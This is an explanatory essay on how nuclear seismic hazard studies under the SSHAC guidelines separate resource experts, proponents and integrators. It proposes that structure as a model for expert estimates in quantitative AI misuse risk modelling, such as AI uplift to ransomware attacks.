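# Resource experts, proponent experts and integrators in nuclear seismic hazard studies as a model for AI risk estimates

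## What do earthquake hazard studies and AI risk models ask of experts?

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often per year ground shaking at a site will exceed each given strength. Engineers use it to decide how much shaking a nuclear plant or a dam has to withstand. The record of past earthquakes is far too short to provide everything the calculation needs, so much of the input comes from the judgment of geologists, seismologists and engineers. For many nuclear sites, these experts follow a procedure named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose recommendations the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1997. In the SSHAC process, resource experts present data and proponent experts argue for a model. A separate team, the integrators, weighs the data and arguments and takes responsibility for the result.

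People who model the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) also have little data. They want to know how much an AI system adds to the danger of, say, a ransomware attack or a biological weapon, but they have few past cases to count, so they too ask experts for estimates. Many of these estimates require knowledge of two fields, and few people know both.

### Source, path and site

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) models how shaking travels from where an earthquake starts to the ground under the building. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) divides the problem into source, path and site.

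The source part covers where earthquakes occur, how large they get and how often they happen. Geologists map faults and dig trenches across them to date old ruptures. Seismologists compile catalogues of recorded and historical earthquakes, and geodesists measure how fast the crust is deforming. The path part covers how shaking changes as it travels. Engineering seismologists fit equations to recordings of past earthquakes, which give a distribution of shaking strengths for a given magnitude and distance. The site part covers how the local ground changes the arriving waves. Soft soil can amplify shaking that hard rock would pass on almost unchanged, so geotechnical engineers drill, measure the soil layers and calculate their response.

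For the source part there is a useful regularity. As Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, explains, the number of earthquakes in a region usually falls off with size according to the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀(annual rate of earthquakes larger than *m*) = *a* − *bm*

The constant *a* sets the overall level of activity. The constant *b* is typically close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. In Baker's worked example, a source produces magnitudes between 5 and 8 with *b* equal to 1. About 44% of its earthquakes fall between 5 and 5.25, and fewer than 1% reach 7.

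The calculation then puts the parts together. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams, describes it as computing a rate for every combination of earthquake and shaking level, then summing the rates of all those above a chosen level:

annual rate of shaking above *x* = sum over all earthquakes of [annual rate of that earthquake × P(shaking above *x* | that earthquake)]

The vertical bar means "given", so *P* here is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming that another has happened. In an invented example, a fault produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake once in 500 years on average, and such an earthquake has a 16% chance of shaking the site harder than *x*. It therefore adds 0.002 × 0.16 = 0.00032 per year, or about once in 3,100 years, to the frequency of shaking harder than *x*. Adding up the contributions of every earthquake that any source could produce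 gives one point on the hazard curve, which plots each strength of shaking against the annual frequency of exceeding it. Repeating the sum for weaker and stronger values of *x* gives the rest of the curve. The frequency falls as the shaking gets stronger.

### Why the record cannot settle the inputs

Seismic hazard studies have to model shaking because seismic records are too short to extrapolate to the rates that matter. The sample plots in NRC's guidelines, for example, show shaking with an annual frequency of one in 10,000. As Baker points out, thousands of years of records from one site would in principle be enough to plot the hazard curve directly, and flood engineers often do something close to that with river records.

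Designing for the worst possible earthquake doesn't work very well, because there may be no single worst one. Baker gives the example of a site near two faults, where the smaller, closer fault shakes stiff structures harder and the larger, more distant one shakes flexible structures harder. In the eastern United States, where many faults are hidden, one can always imagine a magnitude 7.5 earthquake directly beneath the plant. Even after choosing an earthquake, the designer has to choose how much shaking to assume at the site. A common rule takes the mean prediction plus one standard deviation, which 16% of such earthquakes would still exceed.

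Experts therefore have to fill the gap with their own judgment. NRC accepts that competent people can legitimately interpret the same limited evidence differently, and that their interpretations lead to important differences in the final hazard. It also acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the interpretations the evidence can justify, and adds that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Since nobody can check the answer, confidence in it has to come from how people reached it, which is why so much of the guidance concerns who does what.

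### Two kinds of uncertainty

Seismic analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in an expert panel's review of the SSHAC report, defines both. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty (or aleatory variability) is the randomness of the phenomenon itself, which further study does not reduce.

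The 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan shows both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Baker plots how hard it shook a standard structure that sways back and forth once a second, at stations various distances from the rupture. At stations between 1 and 3 kilometres away, the values run from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. A model that takes only magnitude and distance as inputs cannot explain that spread, because the magnitude was the same and the distances were nearly so. It therefore treats the spread as random, which is called aleatory variability. Uncertainty about where the middle of the distribution should lie, and about whether a curve that fits Taiwan also fits South Carolina, is epistemic, and more recordings would help reduce it.

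Whether uncertainty is classed as aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. The National Academies panel describes a site in the eastern United States where one analyst can treat earthquakes as striking at random over a wide area, while another can assume a set of faults whose number, position and orientation are all uncertain. Since so little is known about the faults, both arrive at about the same average hazard, but the second reports far more epistemic uncertainty. The panel concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately lack of knowledge. It gives the example of a coin toss, where the uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, but a rational gambler bets the same way in both cases.

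The panel still finds the analysis of epistemic uncertainty most useful when experts compare the credibility of rival models. Experts must judge how much belief each model deserves, and analysts enter these judgments as weights in a logic tree, a branching set of alternatives.

### An AI misuse model as a chain of nodes

Models of AI misuse have a similar arithmetic, though they go one step further than a PSHA, which stops at the shaking and leaves the damage to other studies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from four factors:

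expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × P(an attempt succeeds) × harm per success

Each quantity in such a model is a node. The third factor breaks down further, because an attack has steps and the attacker usually has to get through all of them. Its value is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success in the steps before. Three of the steps in a ransomware scenario, with the team's baseline estimates for an attack on a small or medium-sized firm, look like this:

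| Step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (running the attacker's code on the victim's machines) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collection (gathering files worth a ransom) | 75% | 90% | 95% |

Using the middle values gives an attacker who has reached the first of these steps a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%, of getting through all three. The team instead fits a distribution to each estimate and draws from the distributions many times, so the final figure reflects the width of the ranges. The ranges are very wide, and the team marked the source material for all three steps as weak.

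"Baseline" here means an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Uplift is the change in an actor's chance of success, speed or scale that comes from using an AI system. It can affect any of the four factors. As an invented example, if a system raised the chance of execution from 50% to 60%, the 32% would become 38%, a gain of one fifth. If it also let each gang attempt twice as many attacks, the number of successful attacks would be 2.4 times the baseline. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by not linking the number of actors to the probability of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers.

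Estimating the baseline already requires expert judgment, as it does in seismology, and estimating uplift is harder. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed why. Incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI. As AI spreads into ordinary criminal work, attacks without it will become difficult to find, which will make the baseline harder to estimate too.

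### One node, two fields

In the execution step, an attacker who already has a foothold in the firm's network has to run hostile code on one machine after another without being stopped. The baseline of 50% rests on observations that a security specialist would recognise. Small firms rarely restrict which programs may run, and many rely on antivirus software that a skilled attacker can evade by disguising the code. When better detection tools raise an alert, there may be nobody free to act on it.

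To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues tie the node to a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems. In effect, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system would be to succeed at this step if a given task were the hardest one the system could solve reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. The experts have to infer from that task what else the system could do, then judge how much those abilities would help the attacker.

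Machine learning researchers can judge what a benchmark score shows about an AI system's capability. They know whether a high score might come from test answers that leaked into the training data, and whether the testers drew out the system's best performance. They also have some idea of how far success on a simplified exercise carries over to an unfamiliar network. Jackson and colleagues think benchmarks are best at indicating that a capability exists, and are poor measures of how likely or consequential its use would be. A researcher who knows everything about the system may have no idea why, for example, half of all attack attempts fail at a particular step today.

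Security specialists know what limits an attacker, or at least know it better than anyone else. As a check on their review process, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity reviewer a deliberately inflated figure of 85% for the execution step, after warning him that some values in the scenario might be false. He thought it a little high and suggested 60%, reasoning that defenders were most likely to catch the attacker at this step or at privilege escalation. No benchmark would have supplied that knowledge, but he could not tell from it whether an AI system with a given benchmark score can write code that antivirus software misses.

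The two halves depend on each other. In an invented example, 50 of 100 attempts at execution fail because antivirus software stops 30 and a person responding to an alert stops 20. An AI system that is good at disguising code could get some of the 30 through, but perhaps none of the 20. If the disguise works two times in three, the node's value rises from 50% to 70%, and if it works one time in three, to 60%. The specialist can supply the 30 and the researcher can supply the disguise's success rate, but the node's value has to be calculated from both. The researcher also can't tell what to measure until the specialist has explained what the antivirus software looks for.

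This section calls a quantity like this a "joint node", meaning that estimating it requires knowledge of both machine learning and a field such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Many nodes are not joint. For example, security experts alone can estimate how many ransomware gangs operated before AI was useful to them. Murray and colleagues also skip the uplift estimate for probabilities that start above 85%, since AI has little room to raise them. That rule excludes the collection step, which starts at 90%. The joint nodes are mostly the ones where AI could change the result.

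Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the risk domain, such as cybersecurity, and that such people are very scarce. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from them for a single risk model, and expect them to be even scarcer in biology, which is further from AI than cybersecurity is. Jackson and colleagues conclude that when different people hold the two kinds of expertise, someone has to decide how to assemble the team.

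In a seismic hazard study, a geologist may know more about a fault than anyone else and present all of that knowledge as a resource expert, but in that role has no say in how much weight it receives. An AI risk estimate can instead be assembled by having an AI researcher and a domain specialist discuss the risk and then asking each for a probability, though each is then estimating a quantity they only partly understand. The two approaches differ on whether the people who know the evidence should also set the probability.

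## Why did nuclear seismic studies separate the roles of experts?

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got very different answers. In both, people who knew the evidence also supplied many of the probabilities. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry later set up a committee to deal with the disagreement, and it recommended separating those roles.

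A major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. The US Geological Survey later reconsidered how likely such an earthquake was, there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accordingly. According to the National Research Council, whose panel reviewed the SSHAC report in 1997, this advice prompted two seismic hazard studies. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to calculate hazard curves for 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, covered most of the same sites in its own study.

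### How Livermore and EPRI used their experts

Livermore set up one panel for earthquake sources and another for ground motion, the shaking that a given earthquake produces at a given distance. The panel members worked alone, according to NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). They told the laboratory which data they wanted, filled in questionnaires and went over their answers with the team leaders by letter, phone or in individual meetings. Livermore held no workshops, did not encourage the experts to discuss their answers with each other and did not publish which expert gave which answers. Its own staff then combined the answers.

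*Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) points out that conventional expert elicitation, the structured collection of probabilities from experts, emphasises the experts' independence from one another. Experts who never meet can't defer to the most senior among them, but they also can't discover that they have understood a question differently.

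EPRI grouped its earthquake source experts into teams, each with a geologist, a seismologist and a geophysicist. All the teams had the same database, and they met in workshops to discuss the data and the rival hypotheses before EPRI's staff questioned each team separately. For ground motion, EPRI's analysts built a weighted combination of models themselves, without an expert panel. In both studies the experts got only limited feedback on how their answers affected the calculated hazard.

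### How one expert can move the mean

The two studies had 56 sites in common and ranked them in about the same order, but Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher. The National Research Council puts the original gap at "orders of magnitude". Its panel plotted the results for three widely separated sites. At two of them, Livermore's median curve was well above EPRI's, and Livermore's results had a much wider spread between the 15th and 85th percentiles. The council adds that individual experts within each study also differed significantly.

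The medians were closer together than the means, because a mean of numbers of very different sizes depends mostly on the largest. In an invented example, four experts estimate that shaking will exceed some level once in 100,000 years, and a fifth estimates once in 1,000 years. The median is once in 100,000 years. The mean, with equal weights, is about once in 4,800 years, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it.

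Livermore had something like this problem. One of its five ground motion experts gave assessments well outside the other four's range, and NRC calls the effect on the mean "significant" without quantifying it. But that expert cannot account for the whole gap. In a follow-up study, Livermore built a composite ground motion model that largely dealt with the outlier, yet its mean hazard stayed systematically above EPRI's at annual frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in a million. According to NRC, that range usually contributes most to a nuclear plant's seismic risk.

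### Was the procedure to blame?

Livermore investigated the discrepancy as early as 1987 and found three causes, all technical. The two groups had set different minimum earthquake sizes for their calculations and used different ground motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock conditions. The National Research Council accepts that these causes explained why the results differed, but objects that they did not explain why competent analysts with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

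The Department of Energy and NRC later found that another important contributor was how the earthquake source experts had handled *a* and *b*, the constants in the Gutenberg-Richter law. NRC describes the problem as a lack of correlation between the two. This problem was the main reason for a formal update of Livermore's results in 1994.

Ignoring the correlation between *a* and *b* can produce earthquake rates that contradict the record. Suppose a region's record shows one earthquake above magnitude 4 every ten years. The pair *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 0.8 fits that record, and so does the pair *a* = 3.8 and *b* = 1.2. If an analyst treats the two constants as independent, the calculation will also include *a* = 3.8 with *b* = 0.8. That combination implies four earthquakes above magnitude 4 every year, 40 times as many as the record shows. It also implies one above magnitude 7 every 63 years,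 compared with one every 2,500 years for *a* = 2.2 and *b* = 0.8.

That error is hard to classify as technical or procedural. The mathematics is wrong, but the mistake is easy to make when experts give the two constants separately on a questionnaire and nobody shows them what the constants imply together. Livermore's researchers eventually concluded that the underlying cause was how they had elicited the experts' inputs. The National Research Council reports that once they took this into account, the gap shrank to "small factors", which it considers satisfactory agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is less satisfied and stresses that a difference remained.

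The three sponsors had already formed SSHAC, a committee of seven, in early 1993. Some sponsors originally wanted it to reconcile the two studies. The committee decided it would be more useful to recommend a better method for future studies, and chose not to do a forensic review of past errors.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) varies in how strongly it attributes differences between hazard studies to procedure. The abstract attributes them to procedure "rather than technical differences". The executive summary names both the inputs and the procedures as key reasons for the gap between Livermore and EPRI, and the introduction says that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. A year later, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) said that differences are "commonly" due to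 process.

The weaker versions fit the evidence better. Livermore and EPRI differed in their models, their assumptions and their use of experts, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of procedure. The reduction after Livermore reconsidered its elicitation is the best evidence that procedure mattered a great deal, but the follow-up work also changed the ground motion model. The National Research Council also complained that the committee never documented in detail how it had drawn its lessons from earlier studies, although the panel had asked it to.

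### Why experts should evaluate instead of vote

The 1998 article lists faults the committee found in earlier studies. Responsibility for the combined result was spread among too many people. Experts didn't meet enough, and their roles were confused, so the same person might argue for one model while supposedly judging all of them. Sponsors had fixed the rule for combining answers in advance, and some experts complained that the combination was a "black box".

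Fixed rules were a problem because the obvious one, equal weights, is hard to justify. Budnitz and colleagues argue from the statistical theory of combining opinions that equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed, equally credible, and either fully independent or about equally dependent on one another. Full independence is unrealistic for people who trained in the same field and read the same papers. The committee therefore aimed for equal dependence. In contrast to Livermore, it proposed intensive discussion so that all the experts would share the same data, models and arguments.

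Discussion alone does not help much if everyone on the panel has come to defend a model, because the result then depends on whom the organisers happened to invite. For example, if specialists were evenly split between two ground motion models but four of the five panel members preferred the first, a vote for favourites would give that model a weight of 80%. If the organisers instead asked all five to judge how well the evidence supports each model, and to allow for what their absent colleagues would argue, the weights could be close to even.

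Budnitz and colleagues thought a hazard study needs advocates. Scientists normally put forward a hypothesis and let their peers attack it, and the committee wanted people to do this as proponents, alongside the resource experts. It wanted different people, or at least the same people at a different time, to act as evaluators of the whole range of views. The sponsors added in a preface that a good scientist does not necessarily have the skills of a good evaluator and integrator.

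The committee also required someone to take responsibility for the inputs and therefore for the result. An analyst may not just collect numbers from experts or the literature and pass them on. At the simpler levels of study, a technical integrator listens to everyone else and takes intellectual responsibility for the model. At the most demanding level, a technical facilitator/integrator shares that responsibility with a panel of evaluators. Budnitz and colleagues say that this person should describe where the evaluators agree and where they differ, and is not a "super-expert" with the final say on which science is right.

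This changes what a panel has to agree on. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus:

- Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
- Every expert believes in the same probability distribution.
- Every expert accepts that a combined distribution represents the panel.
- Every expert accepts that a combined distribution represents the scientific community.

They aim for the last of these and consider it potentially the easiest to reach. Two seismologists who will never agree about a fault may still agree on roughly how their field is divided over it.

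Aiming to represent the whole expert community also gave the committee a way to handle outliers. The article describes an expert in an unnamed earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view one fifth of the total. If the aim is to represent the whole community, and the panel agrees that only one seismicity expert in a hundred would take this position, the integrator can properly reduce its weight to one in a hundred. Without that basis, the integrator would seem to be substituting a personal opinion for the expert's.

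Even an outlier with very little weight can raise the mean substantially. In the earlier example with five experts, cutting the outlier's weight from one fifth to 1% lowers the mean frequency from once in 4,800 years to about once in 50,000, which is still twice the frequency that the other four experts estimated.

### What the National Research Council thought

The National Research Council's panel followed the committee's work independently from 1993 and reviewed its final draft. The panel was "favorably impressed" with the technical facilitator/integrator, which the committee regarded as its main contribution. It also agreed that experts need to understand whether they are acting as proponents or as evaluators. The panel considered the most important message to be that choosing experts carefully and running their discussions skilfully can improve a hazard study.

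The committee's confidence came partly from two trial workshops it had run on ground motion, the subject on which Livermore's panel had had its outlier. By the end of the second, the participants agreed so broadly that the reviewers thought a standard ground motion model for the eastern United States was within reach. This is encouraging, but the committee was testing its own method and had no comparison group.

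The reviewers thought that the full procedure was costly and suitable almost only for critical facilities, and that the report misleadingly implied that the most elaborate level was the key to success. They also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data warranted. They suggested that judgment might be at least as valid as a formula for combining experts' views. If so, the result depends heavily on the integrator's discretion, because no one can check the weights against a formula.

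The panel's most fundamental doubt was whether experts can meet the target of assessing the view of the whole informed community on every relevant issue.

### From an informed community to defensible interpretations

The committee wanted a study to capture the center, body and range of the interpretations that "the larger informed technical community" would have if it conducted the study. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers the tails. "Informed" meant having seen all of the project's data and been through all of its discussions. Since most of the community had done neither, the evaluators had to estimate what those colleagues would conclude if they had. Hanks and colleagues note that the 1997 guidelines gave the evaluators no way to tell whether they had succeeded.

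Many people ignored the word "informed" or took it to mean "expert", and some thought they were supposed to survey their profession. NRC rejects this reading because survey respondents have not worked through the project's evidence, and because they give opinions, whereas a hazard study needs judgments supported by reasoning from the evidence.

NRC therefore restated the goal in 2012 as two activities. In evaluation, the team considers all the relevant data, models and methods that the larger technical community has proposed. In integration, it represents the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations based on that evaluation. NRC also renamed the result from "community distribution" to "integrated distribution". It describes these changes as a clearer wording of the committee's original intent, and the team must still carefully examine the community's views.

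The new wording changes how outliers are weighted. Under the first target, the integrator could justify a weight of one in a hundred by estimating how many specialists held a view. Under the second, the number of supporters is no longer a reason in itself, so a lone specialist with good evidence can deserve far more than 1%. A view that nobody can defend should get no weight, and NRC advises evaluators against giving even a very small weight to a model they believe is completely unsupported. In the five-expert example, judging the outlier indefensible and removing it would halve the mean estimate of the hazard, from once in 50,000 years to once in 100,000.

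NRC requires the team to justify leaving out any model that the community has proposed, and an independent peer review panel must confirm that the justification is sufficient. NRC still sees a risk that evaluators will feel less responsible for the result if the technical facilitator/integrator can give any evaluator's assessment a low weight, or none. It advises using unequal weights only when an expert clearly refuses to act as an objective evaluator and attempts to resolve the problem during the study have failed.

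## How does the evidence become a weighted model?

SSHAC studies come in four levels of effort, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for nuclear plants in the United States. The NRC's 2018 guidelines organise the evaluation and integration phases of a Level 3 study around three workshops, but the integrators build most of the model between workshops.

### Plan and database

The project manager and the project technical integrator, who coordinates the technical work, start by writing a plan. It sets out what results the sponsor needs, who will do what and when, and why the project needs Level 3. The participatory peer review panel, independent reviewers who follow the study from its start, reads the plan early enough to object to the approach. Once the sponsor has approved the plan, the project team should reopen it only if significant new information emerges.

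A Level 3 study usually has two teams of integrators, one for earthquake sources and one for ground motion. They tell a database manager which papers, maps, earthquake catalogues and unpublished reports they want, so everyone works from the same collection. The NRC advises against excluding a dataset just because nobody can show that its collectors followed a formal quality assurance programme. Such a rule would exclude much university and government data, and the integrators have to judge quality themselves anyway.

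The sponsor can also pay for new fieldwork, such as boreholes or trenches across a fault, if the integrators think it could reduce an important uncertainty. The guidelines do not require this. New data may also show that the earlier estimate of the uncertainty was too small.

The integrators record the data they decided not to use as well as the data they relied on. For a regional study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, the team listed in tables everything it had considered and how heavily it relied on each item. Later readers can therefore tell whether the team rejected a paper or never saw it.

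### The first workshop and its missing numbers

Each workshop lasts three to five days and usually has 25 to 50 attendees. Before the first one, the team leaders may run exploratory hazard calculations on existing data to find which inputs change the result most. The first workshop opens with those findings, and resource experts then present the data relevant to those inputs. NRC recommends this order because specialists are usually eager to discuss data but often need steering towards the data that matter for the hazard.

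Resource experts are supposed to present data without interpreting them for the hazard model, but they often interpret them anyway. In a seismic reflection survey, for example, geophysicists send vibrations into the ground and record the echoes. The "data" they present may be the bare echoes, or an image on which somebody has already marked the faults. NRC concedes that earth science has no clear boundary between data and interpretation. It asks the team leaders to save interpretations for the second workshop as far as they can.

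The exploratory calculations can also cause anchoring, which means adjusting an early number too little when new evidence arrives. An integrator who sees an early estimate of 0.3 g for the site may build a model that returns 0.3 g. NRC therefore suggests showing early results in normalized form, with each shaking value divided by the value for a chosen base case.

In an invented example, the base case gives 0.30 g at an annual frequency of one in 10,000, and a rival source model gives 0.42 g. The integrators see these values as 1.0 and 1.4, relative to the base case. They learn that the choice of source model changes the shaking by 40%, which is what they need to set priorities, but they can't tell whether the site is more or less dangerous than they expected. The chart still shows the annual frequencies, because a model can matter a lot for rare, strong shaking and hardly at all for common,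 weak shaking.

The temptation is greater when the sponsor has already chosen a standard plant design certified for a certain strength of shaking. An expert who knew that the calculated hazard was slightly above the certified level would have a reason to favour inputs that lower it, and might do so without noticing. In such cases the NRC considers it very important that the experts do not know the numerical results midway through the project either.

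Most of NRC's other measures against bias warn experts about it and make them defend their judgments. Normalization hides the numbers that could bias experts, so they don't have to resist their influence. It doesn't help with numbers the experts already know, and many of them will have read earlier hazard studies of the same site or nearby ones. For those numbers, the guidelines rely on discussing the problem openly.

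### The second workshop

At the second workshop, proponent experts argue for their models and the integrators question them. The proponents might disagree about where a large historical earthquake struck, or about how to adapt a ground motion equation to a region with a different crust. The team leader tries to schedule rival presentations one after the other, and often sends the speakers questions in advance. Speakers have to discuss their models' weaknesses, how much support the models have in the field, and what they imply for the hazard. The hazard implications matter because a disagreement can be scientifically important but barely change the estimated shaking at the site.

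When proponents cannot attend, the team leader should present their models so that the others can still challenge them. The leader should also help proponents who present badly, because the NRC does not want integrators to judge an interpretation by its proponent's presentation skills.

Review panel members mostly watch during the first two workshops, though they can raise concerns at the end of each day. After each workshop they send written comments, and the team leaders have to reply in writing. The comments and replies go into the project record.

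### Building the logic tree

The integrators then build their models in closed working meetings that typically last three to five days. NRC suggests at least four formal meetings over the project, with one or two members of the review panel as observers.

The integrators can rarely just choose among published models and assign weights. Almost no site has ready-made source models that are adequate for a hazard calculation. Ground motion equations often come from another region, and adjusting them for local conditions effectively turns them into new models. The integrators therefore have to weigh some models they made themselves, which puts some strain on the separation between advocates and judges. NRC insists that they act as integrators and not as proponents when they build models, and has the review panel question their choices later.

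A logic tree has a branching point for each uncertain element of the model. Each branch is a weighted alternative, and the weights at each point add up to one. Multiplying the weights along a path through the tree gives the weight of that combination, and each combination produces its own hazard curve.

The following tree is an invented example with two branching points. The integrators give source model A a weight of 0.6 and source model B 0.4. They give 0.7 to a ground motion model that predicts weaker shaking and 0.3 to one that predicts stronger shaking. The frequencies are for shaking above some level *x*.

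| Source model | Ground motion model | Weight | Frequency per 100,000 years | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weaker | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 |
| A | Stronger | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 8 | 1.44 |
| B | Weaker | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 5 | 1.40 |
| B | Stronger | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 20 | 2.40 |

The last column adds up to a mean of 6.08 per 100,000 years, or about once in 16,400 years. The weighted median is the frequency at which the paths' weights, added from the lowest frequency up, reach one half. The path with a frequency of 2 has a weight of 0.42, and the path with a frequency of 5 brings the total to 0.70, so the median is 5 per 100,000 years. The path with the smallest weight contributes nearly 40% of the mean.

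### Why courtesy weights are a bad idea

Now suppose that another proponent has argued for a model that gives a frequency of 100 per 100,000 years. The integrators think that it is indefensible. Its author is a respected colleague, however, and they would like the study to look inclusive, so they give the model a weight of 0.05 and scale the other weights down by 0.95:

mean = 0.95 × 6.08 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 10.8 per 100,000 years

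The mean has risen by 77%, and a model that none of the integrators believes now accounts for 46% of it. The 85th percentile has risen from 8 to 20. The median is still 5, so anyone who looked only at the median would miss the change.

This could change the design of a plant. An engineer might have to design for the shaking that has a mean annual frequency of one in 10,000, or 10 per 100,000 years. That shaking is weaker than *x* with the original tree, because *x* has a mean frequency of only 6.08 per 100,000 years, but stronger than *x* with the courtesy branch.

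NRC's rule against courtesy weights has three reasons behind it. First, these weights can affect the hazard in unforeseen ways. Second, they corrupt the purpose of the study, because weights should express what the integrators think the evidence supports. Third, the extra branches add computation. A tree with ten branching points and three branches at each has 59,049 paths, and a fourth branch at each point would raise that to 1,048,576.

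The rule works only if the integrators can tell an unlikely model from an indefensible one. If they think the outlying model has a 5% chance of being right, then 10.8 is the correct mean, and leaving the model out would understate the hazard by 44%. The arithmetic is the same whether the model is unlikely or indefensible, so the only safeguards are the integrators' written reasoning and the panel's scrutiny of it.

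A team can also make its tree too narrow. NRC warns that people naturally underestimate their own uncertainty, and that the published models may not cover the full range of possibilities. Integrators can widen the range by building their own models, provided that each has a technical basis. They should not drop a branch until calculations show that it has little effect, and even then, several such branches can have a noticeable effect together.

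### Making the two models fit

The source team and the ground motion team build separate models, and a hazard analyst runs the calculation that combines them. The project technical integrator is responsible for making sure that the two models fit together.

The magnitude scale is the simplest example. Nearly all modern ground motion equations use moment magnitude, which is based on the area of the rupture and how far the rock slipped, so the source team has to express its earthquake rates on the same scale. Suppose the source team used an older catalogue whose magnitudes run 0.3 too high. With *b* equal to 1 in the Gutenberg-Richter law, the calculation would include twice as many earthquakes above any given magnitude as it should (10^0.3 ≈ 2), and neither team would find a mistake in its own model.

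The source team also has to give the ground motion team the depth, direction and tilt of the faults, even in areas where it treats earthquakes as spread over a zone, because most modern ground motion equations measure distance from the whole rupture rather than from a single point. The equations, in turn, have to cover earthquakes as large and as distant as any in the source model.

Both teams also need to know the smallest earthquake that the calculation will include. Studies leave out the many small earthquakes whose shaking has too little energy to matter to engineers. But if the cut-off is below an equation's valid range, the ground motion team has to extrapolate, and several studies have found that such equations tend to predict too much shaking at the lower end of their data.

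A seismic hazard model can count the variability from local soil twice. Part of the scatter in a ground motion equation comes from differences in the ground under the recording stations. The site specialists then add their own uncertainty about how the soil under the plant will amplify the shaking. Removing the differences between stations from the equation's scatter before this step prevents the double counting.

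Engineers who will use the results also have to agree on definitions, starting with whether they want the shaking at the ground surface or at the base of a structure. They also need to know how the study combines the two horizontal directions of shaking. If an instrument records 0.20 g in one direction and 0.45 g in the other, most equations use something close to the geometric mean, which is 0.30 g. An engineer who mistook 0.30 g for the larger of the two values would design for too little shaking.

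The project technical integrator attends some of both teams' working meetings to catch such problems early. NRC also suggests overlapping the teams' sessions at the first workshop. For example, the source team might meet Monday to Wednesday and the ground motion team Wednesday to Friday, with a joint session on Wednesday. In several successful studies, one team's leader also served as project technical integrator. NRC says this worked well for the interface between the teams but could leave that person with a very heavy workload.

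### Feedback, final model and report

When both teams have a complete preliminary model, they summarise it for the hazard analyst in a hazard input document. The document contains the branches, weights and data files, but not the arguments for them. It should be clear enough that the analyst never has to guess what the integrators meant. The integrators check it before the analyst uses it, and a regulator can later use the final version to repeat the calculation.

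The analyst then runs the preliminary model and varies its parts to see which ones change the result most. In the invented tree above, switching from source model A to B multiplies the frequency by 2.5, while switching to the stronger ground motion model multiplies it by 4. The integrators would therefore gain more from another month of work on ground motion than on sources, if they could learn as much about one as the other.

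The integrators present the preliminary model and these results at the third workshop. The members of the review panel, who until then have been observers, question them directly. NRC wants this because the panel would otherwise raise serious objections only when it reviews the draft report, after the integrators have finished the model.

NRC says that the integrators should use feedback from the results to decide where to spend the remaining effort, not as a basis for artificially limiting the models. This means they shouldn't trim branches just to make the hazard look reasonable. NRC also recommends against describing the preliminary model in detail in the project report, because people become reluctant to change a model after putting a lot of work into writing it up. If the integrators make large changes after the workshop, they may need another round of feedback.

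The integrators settle the final model in at least one more working meeting. Small groups may have built different parts of it, but the whole team has to understand and endorse all of it. They then explain the model to the review panel, which can raise any remaining concerns. After that, the analyst runs the final calculations and the integrators write the report, which must be detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the hazard analysis. The panel reviews the draft. Once it has accepted the final version, it closes the study with a letter on whether the procedure and the technical justification were adequate.

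### The four levels

The lower levels have the same goal and the same basic activities, with fewer people and less contact between them.

| Level | Integrators | Peer reviewers | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | About 2 | Little or none |
| 2 | More than 2 | 2 or more | Individual interviews |
| 3 | More than 5 in each team | 4 to 7 | Workshops |
| 4 | 5 to 10 experts, or 4 to 6 small teams, in each subject | 4 to 7 | Workshops |

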